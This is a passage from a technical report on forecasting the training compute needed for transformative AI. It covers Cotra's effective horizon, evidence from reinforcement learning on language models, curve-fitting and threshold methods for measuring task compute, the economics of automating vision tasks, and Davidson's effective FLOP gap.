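Cotra bases her argument for very long horizons on evolution. She thinks a transformative model would need to learn new skills quickly, as people do, and that natural selection produced this ability in people by favouring animals that learned well over their lifetimes. If so, it might take something like a generation, several months or years, to see which of two similar models learns better. She calls this a naive default and gives several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter.

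Imitation can shorten the horizon. A model that learns to reproduce what an expert did gets feedback at every step, however long the expert had to wait to find out whether it worked. This requires recordings of people doing the task well. For customer service calls, Cotra's conservative figure for the horizon is the length of a call, a few minutes, but her best guess is much shorter. Much of the training goes into producing sensible English, for which the horizon is close to a single token, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

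Where there are no such recordings, people can score early actions by how well they expect them to turn out. Cotra compares this to parents praising a child for brushing its teeth, which benefits the child only years later. As in the customer service example, a second model, the reward model, can learn to predict the scores. This helps most when judging an action takes a much smaller model than choosing one, because a few human scores can then train a reward model that scores very many attempts. The danger is that the human scores may be systematically wrong. More data averages out random noise but doesn't correct systematic errors, so the model being trained only gets better at earning scores that reward the wrong thing.

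Developers can also build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. The model learns to take short steps, runs many in sequence to reach a better decision than it could make at once, and then learns to produce that decision directly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go, improved in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and then training its network to prefer those the search had favoured. The method shortens the horizon, but each training example takes more compute to produce. If it cuts the horizon by a factor of 1,000 but needs 100 model runs per example, it reduces total training compute by only a factor of 10.

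Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones. Cotra expected a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length to learn the rules of arithmetic, which would let it do much longer sums.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system that beat strong human players at Dota 2, shows that the horizon can be much shorter than the task. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but Cotra reports that the system played well with a horizon of only about 2 minutes. Using the shorter horizon reduces the formula's estimate tenfold, with everything else fixed. The shorter horizon was enough largely because the system was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre overall strategy. It might not have been enough to match people's long-term planning, so a forecaster who required that should not apply the tenfold reduction. Even with the shorter horizon, OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 years of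 play.

### Evidence from language models trained on long tasks

Since 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning on language models, first for long chains of reasoning and then for tasks in which the model takes many actions by itself, such as fixing a program. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this training gives a model far less information per FLOP than training on text.

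When a model learns to predict text, every token gives it feedback. Ord estimates that a token supplies at most 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning with a pass or fail at the end, a whole attempt supplies at most one bit, and it supplies that much only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, an attempt supplies less than a tenth of a bit. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers typical for early reasoning models, therefore gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For programming tasks that would take a person an hour or two, he guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. An attempt that is 100 times longer gives a hundredth as much information per token, which matches the proportional penalty in Cotra's formula.

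However, this calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, as Ord notes. Developers can give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also far more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works helps a programmer more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains in mathematics and programming, which would be hard to explain if ability depended only on the number of bits. Ord suggests that it teaches narrow skills in depth and contributes little to general ability. If he is right, the information argument should be a bigger concern when forecasting a general system than when estimating the compute needed for a single task.

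A large but constant disadvantage would multiply the compute needed for every result by the same factor. Progress would slow further only if the information per FLOP kept falling during training, which happens when attempts get longer as the model takes on harder problems. If their length grew in proportion to the number of attempts so far, a hundred times the compute would allow only ten times as many attempts.

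A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much running compute. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the estimate rests on little data, that developers have probably made this training more efficient since those models, and that the training also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of running compute. Ord's figure describes how well reinforcement learning scales overall and does not isolate the effect of longer tasks, so a forecaster can learn little about H from it.

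Studies of how performance grows with compute support other parts of the task-level method. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which builds on the work of Hilton and colleagues, found that the best model size follows a power law in training compute, and that a rating of the agent's skill could be extrapolated over up to two orders of magnitude of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve, in which the share of problems a language model solves rises with compute and then levels off at a ceiling. Several common techniques, including training on problems in a chosen order, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling and had little effect on its height. This is a problem for a formula in which a long horizon only multiplies the compute required, because no multiplier is large enough if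 the task requires a success rate above the ceiling.

The most direct evidence comes from *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which compared tasks that needed the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of steps. Greater length alone made training unstable, because the model had more chances to make mistakes and it was harder to work out which decisions had led to success. Giving the model single actions that bundle several steps and dividing the goal into subgoals both worked well as remedies on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies a related idea, adjusting how long an agent may interact with a task according to how competent the agent has become.

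Longer tasks can take more compute to learn than the proportional rule implies. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and receives a reward only if every step is right. It will succeed about once in a thousand attempts at a ten-step task and once in a million at a twenty-step task, so doubling the length makes success a thousand times rarer. A model that already gets 99% of steps right would usually succeed at the twenty-step task, as in the customer service example. The problem therefore mostly disappears if the developer starts with a competent model or with shorter tasks.

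The recent evidence only partly supports a proportional penalty. Each attempt at a longer task takes more compute, and if the only feedback is one verdict at the end, the compute per verdict rises roughly in proportion to the task's length. The number of attempts needed can rise steeply when success is rare at first, but it can stay almost flat when the model has already learned most of what it needs from shorter tasks. The supply of tasks may limit training before compute does. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer can't train a model on a billion ten-hour video games, partly because there aren't that many video games.

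### Choosing a range

A forecaster should therefore start with the training method and derive the horizon from it. For example, a programming job might take a person eight hours and end with the client accepting or rejecting the program. The table uses the model from the video game example, which has three billion parameters and uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Each second of horizon adds 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP of training compute for this model. A real programming model might have to be much larger, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

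| Training method | Horizon | Training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating recorded work, with feedback every few words | 1 second | 6.5 × 10^21 |
| Accurate scores every ten minutes | 600 seconds | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| One reliable verdict after eight hours | 28,800 seconds | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| One verdict, noisy enough to need ten times as many attempts | 288,000 seconds | 1.9 × 10^27 |

The estimates span more than five orders of magnitude for the same job and model. Imitation lowers the estimate the most, but it belongs in the forecast only if recordings exist and matching the people in them is good enough. Intermediate scores also lower it, provided they are accurate and the forecast includes the resources needed to produce them. Building the work out of short steps shortens the horizon but raises the compute per example, so the forecast has to include both effects. Bundled actions, subgoals,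 practice on shorter jobs and starting with a model already trained on text also lower the estimate. Noisy verdicts, rare early successes and unusual but important situations raise it.

The range should be narrower when the feedback is easy to observe. Programs can be tested automatically long before the client sees them, so the bottom two rows are unlikely to describe how anyone would train the model. Good early scores are much harder to find for running a company, since even experienced managers disagree about which decisions will succeed. A forecaster therefore has little basis for ruling out any horizon from a few seconds to several years for such a task, and the compute estimate should be just as wide.

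## Measuring a task's compute requirement from training runs

For some tasks, a forecaster can avoid estimating the horizon by training a series of models with increasing amounts of compute and testing each one on the task. If the scores improve in a regular way, the forecaster can fit a curve to them and use it to estimate the compute needed for the required score. This method doesn't require a comparison with a brain or an assumption about feedback, because the training runs already reflect whatever makes the task hard. But it works only if small models are good enough at the task to show some improvement.

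### Fitting a curve for each task

Plotting scores directly against compute can miss progress, because a small model may score no better than chance over a wide range of compute even while it gets steadily closer to the right answers. Researchers therefore often use the model's loss on the correct answers as an intermediate step between compute and score. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated only on the tokens of the correct answer. It falls whenever the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if the model still gets the question wrong.

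Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, used this method to work out how much compute they would need to match the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They were studying more efficient ways to train language models, including adding layers partway through training. They measured performance with CORE, a set of 22 tasks that includes common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They rescaled accuracy on each task so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. On a yes-or-no task, 75% correct becomes 0.5.

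For each task, they fitted two curves:

B = E + A × (C / 10^18)^(−α)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(sB − b))

C is training compute, B is the loss on the correct answers, and E is the lowest value B can take. The other letters are fitted constants, except for the mathematical constant e. The second curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is nearly flat when the loss is high, steep in the middle and flat again near perfect accuracy.

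Suppose that for some task E is 0.5, A is 1.5, α is 0.2, and s and b are both 4. The curves then give:

| Training FLOP | Loss on correct answers | Rescaled accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 2.00 | 2% |
| 10^19 | 1.45 | 14% |
| 10^20 | 1.10 | 40% |
| 10^21 | 0.88 | 62% |
| 10^22 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 10^23 | 0.65 | 80% |

A forecaster who requires a score of 80% works backwards from that score to the compute. The sigmoid reaches 80% at a loss of 0.653, and the loss curve reaches 0.653 at 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP. A straight line through the scores at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would have given about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twentieth as much.

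The compute requirement depends heavily on the loss floor, E. Raising E from 0.5 to 0.55, with the other constants unchanged, makes the requirement seven times larger. An accuracy of 90% would require a loss of 0.45, which is below the floor, so on these curves no amount of compute would be enough. Yet a forecaster who had trained models only up to 10^20 FLOP would have little evidence about E, because those models' losses would all be well above it.

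### Testing a forecast on a larger model

Chen and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 models trained with between 10^18 and roughly 10^20 FLOP. Eight had a standard design and seven grew during training. For each task, they fitted a separate loss curve for each design but used the same sigmoid to convert loss to accuracy, assuming that a given loss means the same accuracy however the model reached it. Only 17 of the 22 tasks gave a clear enough signal. To estimate the full CORE score, they averaged the 17 predicted accuracies and multiplied by about 0.87, a constant also fitted to the 15 models.

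They then trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest amount used in the fits. The curves predicted a CORE score of 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865, just above the 0.3852 estimated for GPT-3. The error of 0.0028 is about twice the standard deviation they found when they changed the worked examples in the prompts.

This is a good forecast, but eight times is less than one order of magnitude. Chen and colleagues put a modern training run at about 10^25 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much as their test used. The comparison also uses average scores, in which errors on different tasks can cancel, so it doesn't confirm the curve for any single task.

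The requirement also depends on the training method and the data. To match the scores of GPT-3 models of various sizes, the curves imply that the standard design would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing one. Using ordinary web text instead of a selection of educational pages would multiply the growing model's requirement by about 1.5. GPT-3 took nearly 20 times as much compute to reach the same score, although the researchers caution that its training data were different and its score came from a separate evaluation.

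### Recording the compute at which a model succeeds

A forecaster can also measure the requirement without the curves, by recording how much compute a model has used when it first reaches the required score. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in any order.

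The researchers trained both kinds of model from scratch on Sudoku, on finding a path through a branching graph, and on inferring a linear formula from examples. They required 95% accuracy for Sudoku and path-finding. For the formulas, they set a maximum average squared error of 0.5 with 20 variables and 0.2 with 15. They measured the FLOP in one training step and added up the FLOP from every step until the model reached the threshold. If the model reached it between two saved versions, they interpolated on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a model scored 80% after 10^17 FLOP and 100% after 4 × 10^17, the estimate for 95% would be 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

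When a model never reached the threshold, Wang and colleagues recorded its entire training compute budget and marked the figure as a lower bound. On Sudoku, left-to-right models with 22, 67 and 134 million parameters solved no puzzles, so their figures show only that the task takes more compute than the researchers used. A forecaster who averaged in these figures as if they were measurements would be assuming that every unsolved task was just about to be solved.

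Masked diffusion models of the same size solved nearly all the Sudoku puzzles. Someone who had tested only left-to-right models would have had a lower bound but no estimate, and might have concluded that the task needed far larger models. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also define a task's "compute hardness" as the logarithm of the compute used by whichever kind of model needs less. This measure is more useful to a forecaster, since a developer would choose the method that needs less compute. It still depends on which methods and model sizes were tried. Their smaller models, for example, learned the 20-variable formulas earlier than their larger ones.

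### When the curves mislead

Some sudden improvements come from the way a task is scored. On the CORE tasks that require a written answer, a model gets credit only if every token is right, much like a reward that depends on every step. If an answer has ten tokens, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time almost never scores, but at 90% per token it gets 35% of answers right, and at 99% it gets 90%. The score seems to rise suddenly, although the model has been improving all along. Predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, handles this fairly well, provided at least some of the models are good enough to show where the steep part of the sigmoid begins.

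Other jumps reflect a sudden change in what the model has learned. In the formula task, models often predicted little more than the average value for a long time, and then their error dropped sharply once they found the rule. Extrapolating a curve from the flat part would have suggested that they would never find it. When Wang and colleagues trained the same masked diffusion model on path-finding eight times with different random seeds, some runs solved the task and others got stuck. For such a task, it makes more sense to estimate the compute at which a given share of runs succeeds.

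A falling training loss can also be misleading. In the path-finding task, five branches lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal, so the hard part is choosing the first step. During training, a left-to-right model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it can learn to continue a path without learning to choose one. Its training loss fell, but its accuracy on new graphs stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing.

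Multiple-choice questions have a different problem, because the loss on the correct answer doesn't show how much probability the model gives each wrong one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 20% will choose it if every alternative gets 10%, but not if one of them gets 30%. As models improve, they may give tempting wrong answers more or less probability, so a sigmoid fitted to small models may not hold for large ones.

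Noise can make a task impossible to forecast. Chen and colleagues left out five tasks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the standard model trained on the most text scored 4.6 percentage points below chance. On another, CommonsenseQA, accuracy had no consistent relation to the amount of training. Leaving these tasks out is reasonable when forecasting an average, but it leaves anyone interested in BoolQ without a forecast. Excluding tasks that small models can't yet do also tends to exclude the tasks forecasters most want to know about.

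Better training methods can also change a curve's shape. Chen and colleagues find that growing a model during training changes the exponent of its scaling law, whereas researchers had usually expected a new design to reduce compute by a constant factor. They estimate that the saving rises from 1.6 times at 10^20 FLOP to 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP. If that holds, a forecast based on the standard design overestimates the compute requirement by a larger factor the further it extrapolates. The result also suggests that the single multiplier used in effective compute is too simple.

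Early results can even suggest the wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues hid the earlier steps of a path more often during training, which encouraged the model to work back from the goal. This model learned faster at first but ended up less accurate than the one trained in the usual way.

### What it costs to automate vision tasks

All these methods require a target score, which the researchers chose themselves. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) instead asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be. They wanted to find the tasks that American businesses would save money by automating with computer vision (software that interprets images).

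"Beyond AI Exposure" started with O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and about 19,000 tasks. It selected the work activities that computer vision might replace. A manual review of 1,922 combinations of tasks and activities then identified 420 vision tasks, such as interpreting medical scans or checking that a tray contains the right items. In an online survey, people who knew the work estimated the accuracy each task requires and the cost of collecting another training example.

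From the required accuracy, the number of possible answers and the type of image problem, they calculated how many training examples a system would need. Their fitted formula is very steep. The number of examples is proportional to the error rate raised to the power −1/0.12, so halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many. They then added up the cost of a system that lasts five years:

cost = engineering + data + training + the sum over years 0 to 4 of [(maintenance + K × new data) / 1.05^t + (running + K × retraining) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t]

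Here t is the year and K is the number of times per year that the firm retrains the system, which is necessary because the input images gradually change. The 1.05 discounts later costs by 5% a year, and the 1.22 reflects an assumed yearly fall in the price of compute. Only training, retraining and running the system use compute. The firm also has to pay engineers and collect data, however cheap compute becomes.

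Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so automating this task would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, with the same discounting, the savings would be worth about $65,000. They judged that the system would cost far more than the bakery could save.

They found that automation would save businesses money on only 23% of vision tasks, weighted by the wages paid for them. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of vision tasks could technically be automated, and the cost of adapting systems to each business accounts for much of the gap. The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected* reports that 36% of non-agricultural jobs include at least one task that computer vision could automate, but only 8% include one worth automating.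 Vision tasks make up 1.6% of all pay, so those worth automating make up roughly 0.4%.

### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system must match the worker it replaces. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with their study, assumes instead that firms can buy a less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the work.

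To estimate the cost of reaching a given accuracy, they adapted an existing vision model to new tasks in 80 settings. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 500, the images per category from 13 to 1,300, and the model's size from 7,300 to 88 million parameters. They then fitted a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, with an extra term for the number of training steps. They took the required accuracy from a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the jobs. To break the tasks into separate decisions, they used the language model GPT-4o, and researchers checked its answers. Inspecting a truck, for instance, became about 20 yes-or-no checks, and identifying an animal became one choice among 500 species.

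They assumed that the labour a system saves is proportional to the uncertainty it removes:

share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, measured in the same units as loss. H_AI is the system's loss, and H_required is the loss that corresponds to a worker's usual accuracy. With two equally likely categories, H_task is 0.69. If the required loss is 0.1 and the system's loss is 0.3, the system saves about two thirds of the labour.

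Li and colleagues justify this with psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. It may be optimistic for real work, since a radiologist given a shortlist of diagnoses may still have to examine the whole scan.

Under the formula, going from a small system to a medium one, with 100 times the training compute and four times the data, raises the share of labour saved from 80% to 91% when there are two categories, and from 35% to 75% when there are 500. In both cases the next improvement costs more and saves less, so a firm might stop partway.

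Li and colleagues estimate that if each firm has to build its own systems, automation would replace 10.8% of the labour cost of the work that computer vision could do, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one system could serve every business in the country with the same task, the figure rises to 99.6%, nearly all of it from full automation. The figure is higher because far more users share the cost of engineering, data and training, while the task and the required accuracy stay the same.

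These figures are sensitive to the details of the model. All else equal, allowing partial automation should make more tasks worth automating, yet Li and colleagues' figure for individual firms is less than half that of Svanberg and colleagues. The studies measure slightly different things, since Li and colleagues count only the visual part of each task and the labour actually saved, but both studies use the same list of tasks and many of the same prices.

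The fitted scaling law also has a negative floor, so with enough data, training and parameters it predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible. Li and colleagues say the law describes only the range they tested. The estimate for a single national system probably relies more on the doubtful part of the curve, because a larger market justifies buying more accuracy.

For a forecast of transformative AI, the national figure is still more relevant, since a developer could sell the same general model to everyone. That model might also do many vision tasks without further training, which would avoid much of the cost of data and engineering. But if models still have to be adapted to each workplace, automating a task could remain uneconomic long after someone can afford the compute to train a model to do it.

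### Why long, open-ended work is harder to measure

The tasks in these studies have clear answers that researchers can score easily. Chen and colleagues tested each model on all 91,037 CORE questions. A computer can check a completed Sudoku instantly, but judging a research plan might take an expert a day. Measuring a success rate near 50% with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 280 attempts for each model, so testing 15 models would take about 4,200 days of expert time, or roughly 17 working years. If small models almost never succeed, even that much testing would not be enough to estimate the curve's slope.

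The two-stage method also requires a correct answer to calculate the loss against. A good research plan can take many forms, and a model may assign low probability to the one in the test because it would have written a better one. Even with a recorded example of good work, the loss measures how well the model predicts each step given correct earlier steps. In long projects, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, and it may fail at a few crucial decisions that hardly affect the average loss, as in the path-finding task.

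Li and colleagues argue that their framework should extend to language models because these have similar scaling laws. That seems reasonable for tasks such as sorting documents, where someone can list the possible answers. Running a company has no such list of answers, so there is no obvious way to calculate H_task or to determine what loss would match a competent manager's performance.

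## Combining task costs into a requirement for transformative AI

Automating a single task is unlikely to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so a forecaster who has estimated the training compute for several tasks still has to combine the estimates. Adding them up usually gives far too high a total. Developers train a model once on a broad body of text (pretraining) and then adapt it to many tasks. If each task's estimate includes pretraining, the total counts it many times.

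### Three ways to combine the estimates

Suppose a developer wants AI that can answer customer calls, write programs and plan laboratory experiments. The numbers in this table are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Task | Pretraining | Further training | Total if trained separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering calls | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Writing programs | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Planning experiments | 10 | 40 | 50 |

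Adding the three totals gives 76, which counts pretraining three times. Taking only the largest total gives 50, which is right if a model that can plan experiments can also do the other two tasks without further training. Counting pretraining once and adding the further training for each task gives 56.

The choice of rule makes little difference with three tasks but a large difference with a thousand. If each of the thousand tasks needed as much compute as answering calls, adding the requirements would give 11,000, taking the largest would still give 11, and counting the shared base once plus further training for each task would give 1,010.

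Counting pretraining once is the most sensible default, but the total will be too high if training for one task also helps with another, as learning to program might help a model plan experiments. It will be too low if a model needs more parameters to learn all the tasks at once, because a larger model takes more compute to pretrain.

The right way to combine task costs also depends on whether the forecast is about total spending or timing. If different companies train separate models for separate tasks, total spending is the sum of the costs of all the training runs. But each company only has to afford its own run, so the most expensive run determines when all the tasks become affordable.

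### How much long-horizon training pretraining can replace

Pretraining could save the most on tasks with long horizons, since each of their training examples takes so much compute. *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a paper about models pretrained on text and then trained to write computer code, gives a formula for how much data pretraining is worth:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

N is the number of parameters and D_F is the number of data points from the new task. D_T is how many more data points from that task the model would have needed without pretraining.

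For a rough estimate, suppose a transformative model has 3 × 10^14 parameters and needs 10^13 data points, each ten million times longer than a data point in pretraining. The formula implies that pretraining would replace only about 13% of the long data points. A model 1,000 times larger would benefit far more from pretraining and would need about 3.6 × 10^11 long data points, 1/28 of the original number.

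However, the larger model also uses about 1,000 times as many FLOP per data point, so training it would take about 36 times as much compute as training the original model from scratch. A forecaster who ignored this would calculate a 16-fold saving instead. On these numbers, pretraining would let a developer who was short of long examples use far fewer of them, but it would save hardly any compute.

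The estimate is very rough. The constants come from much smaller models moving from text to code, and they might be completely different for a model learning to run a company. The assumed figure of 10^13 data points is also low. Cotra's constants imply 6.5 × 10^14 for a model of this size, which would make the saving smaller still. On the other hand, the formula ignores the length of the data points, so it misses the possibility that a model trained on short tasks can already do longer ones.

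### Averaging short and long horizons

Most tasks require some skills that a model can learn from quick feedback and others that it can't. For such a mixture, the H in Cotra's formula is the average length of a data point, and a few very long data points can dominate that average.

Cotra gives the example of a simulated robot that has to learn to control a complicated body and to choose whether to go left or right. The only reward comes from going left, after 10,000 steps. Learning to move is hard but gives feedback at every step, while "keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is very simple to learn. If the robot needs a million short data points to learn to move and 100 long ones to learn the direction, the average horizon is only about 2 steps.

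She describes three views about how this would work out for a transformative model. One is that nearly all the difficulty is in learning to predict what comes next, as language models do. The concepts learned this way would carry over to other skills with little further training, so the average horizon would stay short.

People with the opposite view think that a substantial share of the data points, perhaps 1% or 10%, must be long, mainly because the model has to practise learning complex skills over months or years. If 1% of the data points last a subjective year each, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, however short the others are.

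The remaining view is that skills carry over partially from each timescale to the next, so the model needs less and less data at longer horizons. A share q of the data has a horizon of one second, the same share of what is left has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on, with the horizon growing tenfold at each step. All the data left at the end has a horizon of a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

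When q is 0.2, 20% of the data points last one second, 16% last ten seconds and 12.8% last 100 seconds. After nine tenfold steps, the remaining 13.4% have the longest horizon, a billion seconds. They contribute 134 million seconds to the average, which is 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years. When q is 0.8, only about one data point in two million has the longest horizon, and the average is 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

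The table adds two other values of q and gives the training compute for Cotra's central model, which has 3 × 10^14 parameters and performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

| q | Average horizon | Share of data at the longest horizon | Training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 13% | 9 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 0.2% | 1.4 × 10^37 |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 0.00005% | 6 × 10^33 |
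| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 0.0000001% | 6 × 10^31 |

Nobody has measured q, and the compute varies by a factor of 15 million across these values. The result also depends on the assumption that some data points have a horizon of 32 years. Even when q is 0.8, those very rare data points contribute more than half of the average horizon. If the longest horizon were a million seconds (about 12 days) instead, the average would fall from 15 minutes to 2 minutes for q = 0.8, and from 4.4 years to 3 days for q = 0.2.

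Cotra initially favoured the view that long horizons dominate, but ended up very uncertain among the three views. She thinks different intuitions about this explain much of the disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive.

### Cotra's totals

Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a single model that learns new skills about as efficiently as a person, so she doesn't have to add up the compute for individual tasks. She envisions a model that could make the economy grow ten times faster, either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering.

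Because she could not settle on a horizon, she made three estimates. In each, she treated every order of magnitude within the range of horizons as equally likely. The last column shows what her formula gives with her central value for every input. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Horizon | Range | Median horizon | Her median training FLOP | Formula with central inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
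| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 2 × 10^38 |

(Her report gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but only 12 days fits the median and the width she states.)

For the short horizon, the formula gives 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or 6.5 × 10^14 data points. At 32 seconds per data point and 10^16 FLOP per second, training takes about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 20 times her median.

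The formula's result is about 20 times her median for the short horizon, 7 times for the medium and twice for the long. Each range of horizons is 1,000 times longer than the one before, but her medians rise by a factor of about 3,000 each time. She calculated them from whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. That should affect all three estimates equally, since only the horizon changes between them, so the discrepancy is unexplained. It is small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between her short and long medians, but a factor of 20 would matter to a forecaster who was confident that the horizon is short.

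Cotra also made three estimates that depend more directly on biology:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, this is 10^24 FLOP. She raises it to a median of about 10^27 because algorithms are less efficient than human learning, and then to 10^28 because the lowest values seem to be ruled out by existing training runs.
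- The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and brain-sized running compute, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Her median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. (Her central inputs give roughly ten times as much here too.)
- The evolution anchor uses all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, and has a median of about 10^41 FLOP.

To combine the estimates, she gives each a probability. As Epoch AI explains, the probabilities add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all the estimates are much too low.

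Combining estimates by probability is very different from adding costs. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP are equally likely. The median is 3 × 10^34, but the average is about 3 × 10^37, because the largest figure dominates it. The median is more useful for forecasting a date, since that amount of compute has an even chance of being enough. Cotra's median still depends heavily on probabilities she chose by judgement.

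### What share of tasks counts as transformative

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson starts from the economy instead. He weights all cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020 and asks what share of them AI could readily perform. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Cognitive tasks include all office work and parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is.

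He measures progress from when AI could readily perform 20% of these tasks, a threshold he admits is fairly arbitrary. One or two successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, while 50% might already be transformative. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their tasks would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

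Davidson also gives a simple way to estimate how much automation would raise output. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can focus on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Running many copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. His best guess for the upper limit is a factor of 1/(1 − x)^3.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by |
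| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 to 2 |
| 50% | 2 to 8 |
| 75% | 4 to 64 |

At ordinary growth of 3% a year, the economy takes about 8 years to grow by a quarter and 23 years to double. Automating 20% of tasks would be a very large change, but hardly another industrial revolution unless it also sped up research. Automating 75% could be one. These figures don't account for shortages of machines and buildings. Including them, Davidson guesses that even unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold until people built more machines and buildings.

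The share of tasks that AI must automate to count as transformative can determine which of Cotra's horizons is relevant. Cotra thought models trained with short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of valuable work, including much of customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and repetitive factory work. A forecaster who requires only a modest share might therefore need just her short-horizon estimate.

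### The gap between the easiest tasks and all tasks

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training a model to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP, and training one to perform the easiest 20% would take 10^32. He calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap, and thinks the gap could be anywhere from about one to eight orders of magnitude. At the growth rate reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay reviewing Cotra's forecast, effective compute would increase 10,000-fold in about four years.

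Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests a small gap between the training compute needed for AI to do 20% of human cognitive tasks and the compute needed to do all of them. In a summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees might not be able to do even 20% of human cognitive tasks, even if evolution had prepared them for those tasks. If a threefold difference in size is enough to go from 20% to 100%, a developer would need a model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, which takes about ten times the compute.

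Differences between people suggest a similar conclusion. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. Extending this to a brain ten times larger gives about 120 more points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger would take about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. He rightly calls this a heroic extrapolation, because nobody has measured a person whose brain is even twice the normal size.

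Jobs are hard to automate in part, which also suggests a smaller gap. The tasks in most jobs depend on one another, and businesses usually take years to reorganise work so that a machine can do some of it. If AI has to fit into existing jobs within a year, a system that can do a fifth of the work may need to be nearly as capable as one that can do all of it.

AI's performance suggests a larger gap. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which puts it at about five orders of magnitude. When he extrapolated language models' benchmark scores, some benchmarks seemed to need about 10,000 times as much compute as others, and he expects tasks in the economy to vary more than the benchmarks do. If the easiest 20% of tasks need only a ten-second horizon while some others need a month, the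 difference in horizon alone accounts for more than five orders of magnitude.

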